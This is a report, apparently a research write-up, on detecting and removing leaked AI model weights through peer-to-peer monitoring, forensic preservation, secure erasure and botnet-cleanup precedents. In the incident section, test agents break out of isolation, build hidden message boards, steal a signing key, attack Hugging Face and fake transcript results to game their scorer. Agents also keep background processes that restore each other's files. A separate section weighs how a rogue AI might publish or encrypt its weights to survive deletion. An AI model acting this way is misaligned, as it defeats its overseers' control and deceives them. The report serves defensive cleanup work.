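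The time between checks matters when someone downloads a model and then leaves the network immediately. At 1 gigabit per second, a 140 GB model takes 19 minutes to download, so the downloader might announce itself only once. If the record of that announcement lasts 25 minutes, an hourly check has about a 42% chance of finding it, while a check every two minutes should almost always find it.

Investigators who don't know the infohash have to crawl the directory for unfamiliar torrents. Wolchok and Halderman did this in May 2010 on Vuze, a smaller BitTorrent directory, and reported the results in *Crawling BitTorrent DHTs for Fun and Profit*. They inserted thousands of their own nodes from one desktop computer and waited for neighbouring nodes to copy records to them. Each crawl took 81 minutes and captured an estimated 20% of the stored records. Over 16 days, they linked 7.9 million addresses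 to 1.5 million torrents.

They obtained the full description, including the file names and piece hashes, for only 26% of those torrents. Of the rest, 30% had a single peer and 82% had ten or fewer. A newly leaked model might have equally few peers, so a general crawl could miss it when removal would be easiest. Popular torrents are easier to find. *MagnetDB* (2025) reports that a continuous crawler on the main directory typically recorded new torrents from major distribution sites on the day of release.

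Wang and Kangasharju (2013) measured how much a crawler misses in *Measuring Large-Scale Distributed Systems*. They crawled small zones of the main directory, each covering 1/4,096 of the possible IDs, in about five seconds per zone. They then placed 50 of their own nodes in a zone, and the crawler found 83% of them on average. The study counted nodes, not sharers of a particular file, but searchers could use the same method to estimate their detection probability (the chance that one sweep finds a copy that is present) by sharing harmless test files and counting how many the crawler finds.

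Starting a crawler early may also reveal where a leak began. In *Spying the World from your Laptop*, Le Blond, Legout and colleagues (2010) collected 148 million IP addresses from one machine over 103 days and identified the original provider's address for 70% of the content they monitored. But an address leads to an internet connection, not directly to a person. It may belong to a VPN company whose customers share it, or to a copyright owner's monitoring computer.

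### Why one file can have several infohashes

*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) defines the infohash in the original version of BitTorrent as a hash of the whole info dictionary. If two people share identical weights under different folder names or with different piece sizes, they create two infohashes and two separate swarms, and investigators watching one swarm will not see the other.

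The developer can look for the other swarms by comparing piece hashes. If a torrent contains a single file, its pieces start at the file's first byte, so the developer can hash the original at each common piece size and check for matches. In a torrent with many files, one piece may contain the end of one file and the start of the next, so the piece hashes also depend on the order of the files.

BitTorrent version 2 gives each file its own hash tree. The program divides the file into blocks of 16 KiB (16,384 bytes) and computes a SHA-256 hash of each. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. A 5.12 GB weight file has 312,500 blocks and needs 19 rounds of pairing. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification v2* (Cohen, 2008) states that identical files always have the same root, whatever their names or the torrent's piece size.

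A developer can therefore compute one root for each weight file and use it to recognise the file in any version 2 torrent. The DHT can be searched only by infohash, so the searchers still have to collect torrent descriptions and compare the roots. They can also request the hashes of individual blocks from a version 2 peer to find the unchanged parts of an edited file without downloading the weights.

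Many torrents still use version 1 of BitTorrent. Others are hybrids of versions 1 and 2. According to libtorrent's *BitTorrent v2*, a hybrid has one infohash for each version and can form two swarms. A crawler therefore has to query both.

### IPFS

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), another peer-to-peer network, labels each file with a content identifier (CID) computed from the file's contents. The software first splits the file into blocks, so the same weights can have different CIDs if the block settings differ. A computer that offers the file places a provider record in a DHT, which links the CID to the computer's address. In the network's standard software, these records expire after 48 hours unless the computer renews them.

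IPFS's directory is small enough to crawl in full. For *An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026), Ramirez, Díaz-Aranda and colleagues crawled it 360 times in April 2026. They found 8,166 reachable nodes on average, and each crawl took 6 minutes 48 seconds. But a list of nodes does not show what they store. According to *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025), nodes respond only to requests containing the correct CID, and crawlers cannot see clients, which are computers that use the directory without helping to run it.

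Clients become visible when they connect to a monitoring node and request a file. In *Monitoring Data Requests in Decentralized Data Storage Systems* (2021), one monitoring node was connected to 54% of the network on average and another to 49%. Together they covered 67%, compared with about 77% if their connections had been independent, so adding monitors helps less than you would expect from their separate coverage.

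Many people reach IPFS through gateways, which are websites that fetch files from the network for ordinary browsers. A gateway's operator can block a CID, and some operators share a blocklist. This stops downloads through those gateways, but anyone running IPFS software can still get the file from the computers that hold it.

### Copies that monitoring cannot see

All these methods detect only copies that someone is offering or transferring. If a seeder closes the BitTorrent program, its announcement disappears within about half an hour, but the weights stay on the disk. A copy on an unplugged drive never appears. The directory keeps no history, so investigators can't look up who was sharing a torrent last year unless someone recorded it at the time.

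Investigators can also see little of what private groups share. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a BitTorrent site for open-weight models that admits people by application or invitation. The site publishes its catalogue, but only members can obtain the torrents. Programs normally keep torrents from such sites out of the DHT, so investigators would have to join the group or get its tracker's records. They can see even less of a transfer between two people over an encrypted connection, because neither computer needs to advertise the file.

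A downloader can also hide in a public swarm by using a modified program that looks up the peers and takes the file without announcing itself, so only the computers it contacts see its address. When a crawler stops finding an infohash, the searchers can conclude that no one is openly sharing that torrent, but any number of dormant copies may remain.

### What removal achieves

BitTorrent has messages for requesting and sending pieces, but none that deletes a piece from another person's computer. Searchers can only make the file harder to find or persuade people to stop sharing it, unless they gain control of the machine that holds it.

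| Measure | What it can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting from an index site | People finding the link there | The swarm and links elsewhere |
| Notice to a seeder's internet provider | Sharing by that customer | The file on the customer's disk |
| Seizing a server | Sharing from that server | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Blocking at an IPFS gateway | Downloads through that gateway | Copies on other computers |
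| Flooding the DHT with uncooperative nodes | Some new lookups | Peers that find each other in other ways |

Delisting a file has little effect because indexes are easy to rebuild. Wolchok and Halderman's system created a search engine covering about a million torrents in under two hours. They concluded that copyright owners might do better to act against individual sharers and spread corrupted files.

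Copyright owners already join torrents to collect IP addresses for legal notices, as *Pushing BitTorrent Locality to the Limit* (2010) notes. An internet provider can match an address to a customer and pass on a warning, but it cannot delete the file from the customer's computer. A seeder behind a VPN may never receive the warning.

Police can remove a copy by seizing the server's disks, and the server's logs may reveal who downloaded the file. Seizure works best very early, because if the only seeder goes offline before the other peers collectively have every piece, none of them can complete the file. But a 140 GB download takes just over three hours at 100 megabits per second, so investigators would have very little time.

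Flooding works because nodes choose their own IDs. Anyone can run many nodes with IDs close to an infohash and have them withhold the sharers' addresses. But downloaders could still get those addresses from trackers or other peers, and the operators would have to keep the nodes running indefinitely.

The longest-running attempts to remove files from these networks concern child sexual abuse material. *Measurement and Analysis of Child Pornography Trafficking on P2P Networks* (Hurley, Prusty and colleagues, 2013) analysed a year of observations by American police on two older file-sharing networks, Gnutella and eMule. The officers searched for files that matched a list of about 384,000 hashes. On Gnutella, 90% of the files found were each shared by 20 or fewer installations of the software, and only about 30% were available on more than 10 days of the year. Hurley and colleagues calculated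 that arresting the users who contributed most to availability would remove files fastest, but with sharply diminishing returns. They also estimated that American police could have only a partial effect even with unlimited resources, because the sharers were in more than 100 countries.

Hurley and colleagues remark that no user of the 1.8 million eMule installations had changed even one bit of a listed file to avoid detection. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the police tools recorded only files whose hashes matched the list and would have missed anyone who had altered every file.

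Files lasted longer on BitTorrent. *Characterization of Contact Offenders and Child Exploitation Material Trafficking*, which covers mid-2011 to 2014, found that known abuse files there had a survival rate near 100% despite continuing arrests. A stolen model could be easier to suppress at first, since it is far larger and may have only a few sharers. But once many people want it, these results give little reason to expect policing to remove it.

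### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and together would take about 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and CyberScoop reported that the model was easily available through various torrents. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

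Meta sent takedown requests to the websites. In one notice, it called a GitHub user's copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", Vice reported, and that page went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive also warned users against uploading the weights. These steps removed some public copies, but they did not delete files people had already downloaded or stop the torrents. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, which left it with less reason to pursue the old ones. As a result, nobody tested how much a longer, more determined effort could have removed.

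In 2026, Anthropic accidentally included about 512,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code in a software update, according to a fact-check quoted in Halligan's *AI wobbles, leaks*. The company withdrew the update and had copies taken down, but other people had already mirrored the code. A developer also published a rewrite in another programming language, which stayed on GitHub and gathered more than 50,000 stars (users' bookmarks). A search for the original files would miss the rewrite, just as a search for a model's original weights would miss a distilled model. However, the leaked code was far smaller than a large model, so people could copy it much faster.

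### Would a rogue AI share its weights publicly?

No one has publicly reported a rogue AI sharing its weights over a peer-to-peer network, so we have to judge whether one would by considering what it would gain and lose. The main gain is durability. Strangers would store and distribute the weights at their own expense, and an agent that had lost its machines could download the weights again using only the infohash.

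Some people already try to preserve models in this way. On 30 November 2026, LibreAGI's catalogue listed 33 open-weight models totalling about 936 GB, 23 of them altered to stop them refusing requests. Members earn four times the normal credit for seeding a model that has only one copy. Another site, Pirate Face, advertises models that "can never be taken down" in *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, a promise that depends on people continuing to share the files.

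Sharing the weights through a public torrent would make them harder to remove, but it would also reveal the leak. The developer would have proof of it, a sample of the exact weights and a list of addresses to investigate. Rivals could also run the model, retrain it or study it for weaknesses. Wolchok and Halderman expected the same trade-off for human file sharers. They predicted that the DHT would make illicit torrents harder to suppress but would not hide the people who used them.

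An AI could avoid some of this drawback by publishing its weights as an encrypted archive with a dull name and keeping the key. But strangers have little reason to store a huge file they can't open, so the AI would probably have to seed it from its own machines, which gives up most of the benefit of using a peer-to-peer network.

An AI built on an open-weight model risks less by publishing its weights on a peer-to-peer network, because they are already public, but it gains little unless the websites hosting them take them down. For a secret model, hidden private copies seem the better choice while nobody is looking for them. Publishing becomes more attractive once a cleanup begins, because secrecy is then less useful and the AI may soon lose its remaining machines. A human thief or sympathiser could also publish the weights at any time, regardless of what the AI does. Investigators should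 therefore have crawlers running, loaded with the developer's BitTorrent piece hashes and version 2 roots, before they start shutting agents down.

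## What must be done with a copy once it is found?

When a sweep finds a copy, investigators save evidence, look for linked copies and cut off anyone who could run the file before they delete it. The deletion may take minutes, but old versions and backups can survive for months, and an outsider can never be certain that no copy remains. OpenAI had to do much of this in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It found another version of the model, even in its own systems, six days after it had reported the rest locked down.

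### Saving evidence

A copy's creation date, its owner's account and the machine's logs can lead investigators to other copies, and wiping the machine destroys most of this evidence. If the machine is running, investigators should copy its memory before they switch it off, because any encryption keys in memory are lost when the power goes off. They then copy the disk and ask the provider to keep the account's login, transfer and billing records. Hashing everything they save lets them show later that nobody has altered it.

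Investigators don't need to keep a copy that exactly matches a model the developer still has, because its hash is enough to identify it. They do need to keep one sample of an altered copy, or of a checkpoint the developer no longer has, to make new hashes and fingerprints. The sample is as dangerous as any other copy. One way to secure it is to encrypt it, store it on a drive with no network connection and divide the key between two organisations, so that neither can decrypt it alone.

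OpenAI's response shows why it helps to save files before removing them. Its agents had used someone's account at an outside storage company to hold credentials and attack tools. OpenAI preserved those files when it took them down, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

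### Looking for linked copies

Some files come back after deletion because another system restores them. A storage service may replicate the file to a second region, a scheduled task may download it again, or an active agent may check on it and replace it.

Agents restored missing files during the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a team of agents that had put a modified program in a shared cache and made one agent responsible for it. When the program vanished and that agent did not respond, another announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. Two other agents agreed to run background processes that checked each other's files and uploaded them again if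 they were missing or changed. These files were part of a scheme to cheat in a test and did not contain weights, but agents could protect a weight file in the same way if they had somewhere to store it.

Investigators should check which accounts and machines read the copy, where the storage service replicates it, and whether any scheduled task refers to it. If they find the same access key on two machines, they should examine both before changing either.

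### Deleting each copy at once or all together

Deleting a copy right away removes the risk that somebody will run it or copy it later. Waiting gives investigators time to find other copies and see who comes back for the file. Suppose they know of three copies, and each has a 1% chance per day of being restarted or copied again. If they leave all three alone for five days, there is a 14% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>) that this happens at least once.

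The main argument for waiting to delete a copy is that an agent may notice the first deletion and react before investigators reach the other copies. Wijk and colleagues report that when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one posted a message telling the others that a login token no longer worked. A rogue AI that learned of a deletion this way could move its remaining copies, encrypt them with new keys or publish them.

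Investigators can avoid most of this trade-off by freezing each copy when they find it and deleting them all later. The provider leaves the file visible in the customer's account but stops anyone from reading or copying it. An agent that only checks the list of files won't notice the freeze, but one that tries to open the file will. If the provider can't or won't freeze a copy, when to delete it depends mainly on whether any agents are still running. If some are, it is often worth waiting briefly to act on all the copies together. If none are, waiting gains little, and investigators should delete the copy as soon as they have saved the evidence and have the owner's permission or legal authority.

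### Cutting off access

The provider suspends the account, closes its network connections and revokes its passwords and access keys. It also has to end existing sessions, which can remain valid after a password change.

If an intruder has stolen a service's signing key, the service's owner has to replace the key as well as revoke individual credentials. Many services give each user a token, a short piece of data that proves who the user is, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with that key can make a valid token for any account, including an administrator's. The owner also has to make the service reject tokens signed with the old key.

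### Overwriting, cryptographic erasure and physical destruction

Ordinary deletion removes a file's entry from the directory and marks its space as free. The weights stay on the drive until new data replaces them, so recovery software may be able to restore them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on removing data more thoroughly. The current version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 edition. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the file. The table is based on Cyber Compliance Watch's summary of the three methods.

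| Method | How it works | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the storage that users can reach | Casual recovery |
| Purge | Erases whole blocks of the drive or destroys the encryption key | Recovery in a specialist laboratory |
| Destroy | Shreds or burns the drive | Any recovery |

Overwriting a 140 GB file at 200 MB per second takes about 12 minutes. Overwriting works well on a traditional hard disk, where the new data normally goes in the same place as the old. A solid-state drive spreads writes across many memory blocks to reduce wear, so it may put the new data elsewhere and leave the old weights in blocks that ordinary software can't reach. Investigators then need to use the drive's built-in erase command, which usually wipes everything on it.

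Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted weights unreadable by destroying the key, which is quick however large the file is. It also makes any backups encrypted with the same key unreadable, even if investigators don't know where they are. But it works only if investigators destroy every copy of the key. It has no effect on weights that someone stored before switching on encryption, or on a decrypted copy on another machine.

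It therefore matters who created the key. A provider that manages its customers' keys can destroy a key and check its records to see whether anyone exported it. If a rogue AI encrypted the file itself, investigators can't tell how many copies of the key it kept, so they have to delete the file as well. The new NIST guidelines explain when organisations may rely on keys managed outside the storage system, and refer readers to separate standards such as IEEE 2883 for the technical details of most other methods (NIST, 2025).

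Cloud companies often delay destroying a key in case the customer has made a mistake. Amazon's key service imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an authorised user can cancel the deletion. Investigators must therefore first make sure the intruder has lost access to the account.

Physical destruction suits drives that police have seized, but it is rarely practical in a cloud data centre, where each file may be spread over many drives that also hold other customers' data.

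All three methods require investigators to know where the data or its keys are. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows this, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of its storage devices.

### Old versions, snapshots and backups

Cloud services keep extra copies to protect customers from accidents, and each kind needs its own treatment.

| What may survive | Why | How to remove it |
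|---|---|---|
| Older versions | With versioning on, Amazon S3 hides a deleted file but keeps its earlier versions | Delete each version by its ID |
| Recently deleted files | Google Cloud Storage keeps them for seven days by default | Turn this setting off before deleting, or wait |
| Replicas | S3 does not pass on the deletion of a specific version to replicas in other places | Delete the file in each place |
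| Snapshots | Deleting a server or its disk does not delete earlier snapshots of the disk | Delete each snapshot and any machine image based on it |
| Locked files | A retention lock can stop even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date | Destroy the encryption key or have the provider close the account |

A thief could set a retention lock on purpose to protect a copy.

A deleted copy remains longest in the provider's own backups. Google Cloud's published timetable allows about two months to remove deleted data from active systems, which may include a recovery period of up to a month. Its backups expire within six months of the deletion request. If a customer deletes a copy on 1 January, parts of it may remain until the end of June.

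The danger during those months is small, because customers can't retrieve files from Google's internal backups and Google has no reason to restore this one. Investigators should first remove the snapshots and old versions inside the customer's account, since anyone who regains access could quickly restore the weights from them. They can't count the copy as purged until the backups have expired too.

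To check the deletion, the provider lists the account's files, versions, snapshots and replicas again. It also tests whether the old credentials still work and hashes any large files that remain. It should repeat the check after the last backup expires, in case an automatic process has restored the file.

### Evidence that a copy is gone

Investigators can test whether a company has a file by choosing a random number and asking for a hash of the number and the file together, but no equivalent test shows that a company doesn't have a file. If investigators ask for a copy that a company says it has deleted, the company will reply that it no longer has it, and a company that had secretly kept the copy could give the same answer.

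The closest thing to proof that a copy has been erased is a test for small devices called a proof of secure erasure. An inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it, it had no room to keep anything else. The inspector has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and the test can't show whether someone copied the contents beforehand.

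A complete audit log of reads would show whether anyone downloaded the weights before the copy was deleted. However, Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage don't log every read by default, so investigators may find a record of the deletion but no record of earlier downloads.

An intruder may also have tampered with the logs. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts from the July incident. The cases they found were small tests. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the saved message board in any important way, but could not rule it out, because OpenAI saved it after agents had gained administrator rights. Logs are much stronger evidence if they are kept on a separate system that the intruder never had access to.

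An attestation is a signed statement that someone has deleted the data. The July 2025 draft of the NIST guidelines included a sample "certificate of sanitization". A company that signs a false attestation may face legal penalties. A security chip can also sign a statement that a particular machine ran a particular erasing program. Neither statement rules out copies on other machines.

### OpenAI's cleanup in July 2026

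OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. From May, agents also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another. On 26 June they exploited a flaw in it to gain administrator rights. The table lists what OpenAI removed or shut down over the following weeks.

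| Date | What OpenAI removed or shut down |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | The compromised Artifactory system and the credentials agents had used |
| 20 July | 22 administrator accounts and 6 pods (groups of running programs) created by models, and 311 repositories used for messages |
| By 23 July | All work using the family of research models involved, with the weights locked down |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main research model and models derived from it |
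| 29 July | One more checkpoint from the same family |

The first cleanup began after heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that let agents run commands. They saved the old system's storage and brought a new system online early on 6 July. Switching systems wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The response leaders did not know how important the board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

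OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the new system went online, and later that day they built another message board out of folder names. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. The cleanup had removed the old messages and credentials, but OpenAI was still running a model that had learned to work around its controls.

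Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 13 July agents also used a new flaw in Artifactory to steal its signing key. Six days later, agents running a different model found the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all of this in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents made themselves an administrator token and regained control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode and reports that the new agents' model belonged to the same family as Astra.

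This key was stolen a week after the cleanup on 5 and 6 July, so the cleanup did not miss it. But the episode shows that what one model leaves behind can help another that had no part in the original break-in. A cleanup therefore has to remove stolen keys and attack tools as well as weights.

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a cluster of machines. After the removals on 20 July, OpenAI began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. A rebuild takes longer than deleting known accounts and programs, but it can also remove any that investigators haven't found.

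OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage instead of destroying the research model. It also removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again with new keys. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. It shut down the extra checkpoint the next day.

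OpenAI describes that checkpoint as "low-traffic", so it was apparently still in use rather than dormant. It had not escaped OpenAI's own systems, and the company had the original weights and needed nobody's permission to search, yet finding it took at least six more days. A stored checkpoint with no traffic would have been harder to notice. This is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it missed the checkpoint or how it found it, so the delay can't be used to estimate how long other searches would take.

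### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

OpenAI's technical report, its August summary and its July updates don't state whether any model weights left the company. The METR and Redwood review did not settle the question either, because Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that the extent of the security breach was outside their scope. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July.

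There are some reasons to doubt that weights left. The isolated computers carried out the agents' commands, which doesn't require storing the model. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to trick the system that scored their test, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how that system worked. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731 MB dataset that agents brought into its systems. A large model's weights would be hundreds or thousands of times larger.

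Agents had internet access for days, stored data in an outside account and had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had some of what they would have needed to move a large file. The published evidence makes a leak look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to show that no copy was running on someone else's computer. The writer did not think a leak was especially likely, but wanted AI companies to answer this question after every escape, with enough evidence to convince independent experts. OpenAI can't prove that no copy exists anywhere, but it could publish which systems held the weights, whether its access logs cover the whole period before the lockdown, and how much outgoing traffic it can't explain. Independent investigators could then check whether agents had been able to alter those records.

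## How completely have past cleanups of malicious software worked?

Defenders have often cut criminals off from their botnets, which are networks of hacked machines under one operator's control. None of the large cleanups described here is known to have removed the malware from every machine, and some of the botnets came back. These cases are the closest available evidence on how a search for an AI's dormant copies might go.

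Infected machines usually contact a control server for instructions. Defenders who take over the server's address can cut off the operator and record every machine that connects, a technique security researchers call sinkholing. This shows where the infections are but leaves the malware in place.

### Conficker: a million infections after six years

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them, so the operators needed to register only one to send new instructions. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the bodies that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses every day. The group made small mistakes twice that March, and the operators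 used them to give some machines a new version. This version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates between infected computers.

The group still cut the operators off from most of the botnet. But in its 2010 review, it said its biggest failure was that it hadn't cleaned the infected computers. More than 5 million remained infected with the worm.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records up to September 2014 to measure how fast the infections disappeared in 62 countries. They couldn't simply count internet addresses, because many German connections, for example, get a new address every 24 hours, so one computer could appear seven times in a week. They compared hourly counts instead and fitted this formula to the decline:

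bots(t) = H × e<sup>−γ(t − t<sub>P</sub>)</sup>

H is the number of infections at the peak, t<sub>P</sub> is the week of the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, or a fall in infections of about 37% a year. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. After six years nearly a million machines were still infected, though the operators had abandoned them long before. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

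Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national programmes that told internet providers which customers had infected computers and helped those customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries than elsewhere. The difference in decline rates had a p-value of 0.54, so chance could easily explain it. But only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

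The internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the Windows versions it infected, which suggests that owners of infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

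Leaving harmless Conficker infections in place was risky, because the weaknesses that had let Conficker in were probably letting in other malware too. About 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a more recent and serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's. When the researchers compared addresses day by day, the overlap was 6%, which was still large.

Automatic cleaning looks more promising than asking owners to act. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which also deliver Microsoft's malware removal tool. When infections peaked, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable computer as countries with little, after adjusting for differences in technological development. Finland is an exception to the poor record of organised cleanup. Its internet providers and government agencies have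 run a notification and cleanup system since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low.

### Emotet and Mozi: sending an uninstall command

Emotet spread through email, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. American officials estimated that it had infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, when police in eight countries took over its control servers. German police then used the servers to send infected computers a program that removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. The program did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

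In November 2021, researchers found another botnet, TrickBot, installing a new version of Emotet on machines it controlled. Someone had kept Emotet's source code and could build the program again, so its return didn't depend on a computer that the police had missed. The stored code served much the same purpose as a dormant copy of an AI's weights.

Mozi, which infects routers, video recorders and other small devices, survived without its operators. One earlier estimate was that it had infected up to 1.5 million devices in total. Infected devices find one another through BitTorrent's distributed directory, and each can supply the malware to new victims. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced Mozi with a program that shut it down.

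In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored the Mozi network for ten months in 2025. They recorded attacks by infected devices on addresses they monitored, and queried Mozi devices for their lists of other members. They found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study. The malware was no longer being developed, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

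Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so the network survived by continually infecting new or recently cleaned devices. But the researchers found 83 devices that stayed active throughout the months they spent collecting membership lists, and 71% of the other devices had listed at least one of them. New vulnerable devices also kept appearing. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of attacking addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. Mohammed and colleagues warn that the original operators could revive Mozi, because many devices still have instructions to contact a web address that is registered but offline.

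### PlugX: a worm on unplugged drives

The closest parallel to a dormant weight copy is a version of the PlugX malware that spreads on USB drives. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop it. By 2023 the hackers had abandoned a control address that infected computers were still contacting. The French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7, according to its researchers Aime and Meslay in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024).

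Over six months, about 2.5 million different internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted Sekoia's server, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. Much of the difference is probably due to computers changing addresses, so the daily figure is a better guide to the size of the botnet than the total, which some news reports gave as the number of infections. The daily figure still misses computers that were switched off.

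Sekoia found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The command cleaned the computer but not its USB drives, so Sekoia also designed a program that could clean any infected drive connected at the time and restore the user's files, as SecurityWeek reported. The program could not clean unplugged drives. The worm can stay on such a drive for a long time, according to Vumetric's *French Authorities Launch Operation to Remove PlugX Malware from Infected Systems* (2024), and can infect a computer when someone next uses the drive.

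Sekoia could have sent the command worldwide but worried about the legality of changing other people's computers, The Record reported. The company left the decision to each country's authorities. Of the 34 countries that asked for records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in active cleaning and ten went ahead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. That campaign sent 59,475 cleaning programs to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number of addresses Sekoia had seen on a typical day. The number of computers cleaned is unclear because one address can serve a whole office and a cleaned computer can be reinfected from a drive.

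The FBI ran the American part of the operation under nine successive warrants, from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. It first tested the deletion command to check that it would not affect a computer's normal functions or collect its contents. The command then instructed PlugX to delete the files it had created, stop running and delete itself, according to Courthouse News. The court let officials delay telling the public until January, and the FBI notified owners through their internet providers. The operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

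At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The FBI cleaned less than a tenth as many computers, but one computer may have used many addresses, so these figures don't show what share of the infected machines it cleaned. Still, the FBI could clean only computers in the United States that contacted the server while a warrant was in force.

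These warrants are a useful precedent for deleting weights from hacked computers without first asking each owner. But PlugX was unusually easy to remove, because it had a built-in deletion command that the FBI could use, and everything the FBI deleted was malware. A weight file has no such command, so investigators would need another way to run a deletion program on the machine. If the weights were from a public model, the owner might also have downloaded them for a legitimate purpose.

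### TV-box botnets in 2025 and 2026

The Kimwolf botnet mainly infects cheap Android TV boxes, which its operators use to flood websites with traffic or to disguise the source of other people's connections. It had infected more than 2 million devices by January 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026). The network company Lumen blocked over 550 control servers belonging to Kimwolf and its sister botnet Aisuru in four months. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reported that the operators set up replacements within hours each time.

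After defenders twice took down Kimwolf's web addresses in December 2025, its developers changed how infected boxes find the control server. The new version looks up the server's address in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers keep copies of the blockchain, so no single registrar can hand the name over to police, CyberScoop explained. If the lookup fails, the malware uses a hidden address on Tor, an anonymity network.

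Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *Kimwolf v7* that it discovered this version of the botnet's malware on 3 February 2026. The US Justice Department and its partners seized the botnet's control servers on 19 March, and police arrested its alleged leader in Canada in May. Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* concludes that the operators were already leaving the system when the authorities acted against it. The new version shows that the operators had prepared for a takedown, but because Unit 42 found it before the seizure, it doesn't show how many devices they controlled afterwards.

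BADBOX is clearer evidence of a comeback. Researchers found the original malware in 2023, built into more than 74,000 devices. BADBOX 2.0 infected more than 10 million devices in 2025. In November 2026 the security company HUMAN disrupted BADBOX 3.0, which reused parts of both earlier versions, according to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026). One of the networks that rent out victims' internet connections had reappeared under a new name and advertised about 200,000 devices. The operators also kept their programs on several websites and servers so that infected boxes could still download them if one was blocked.

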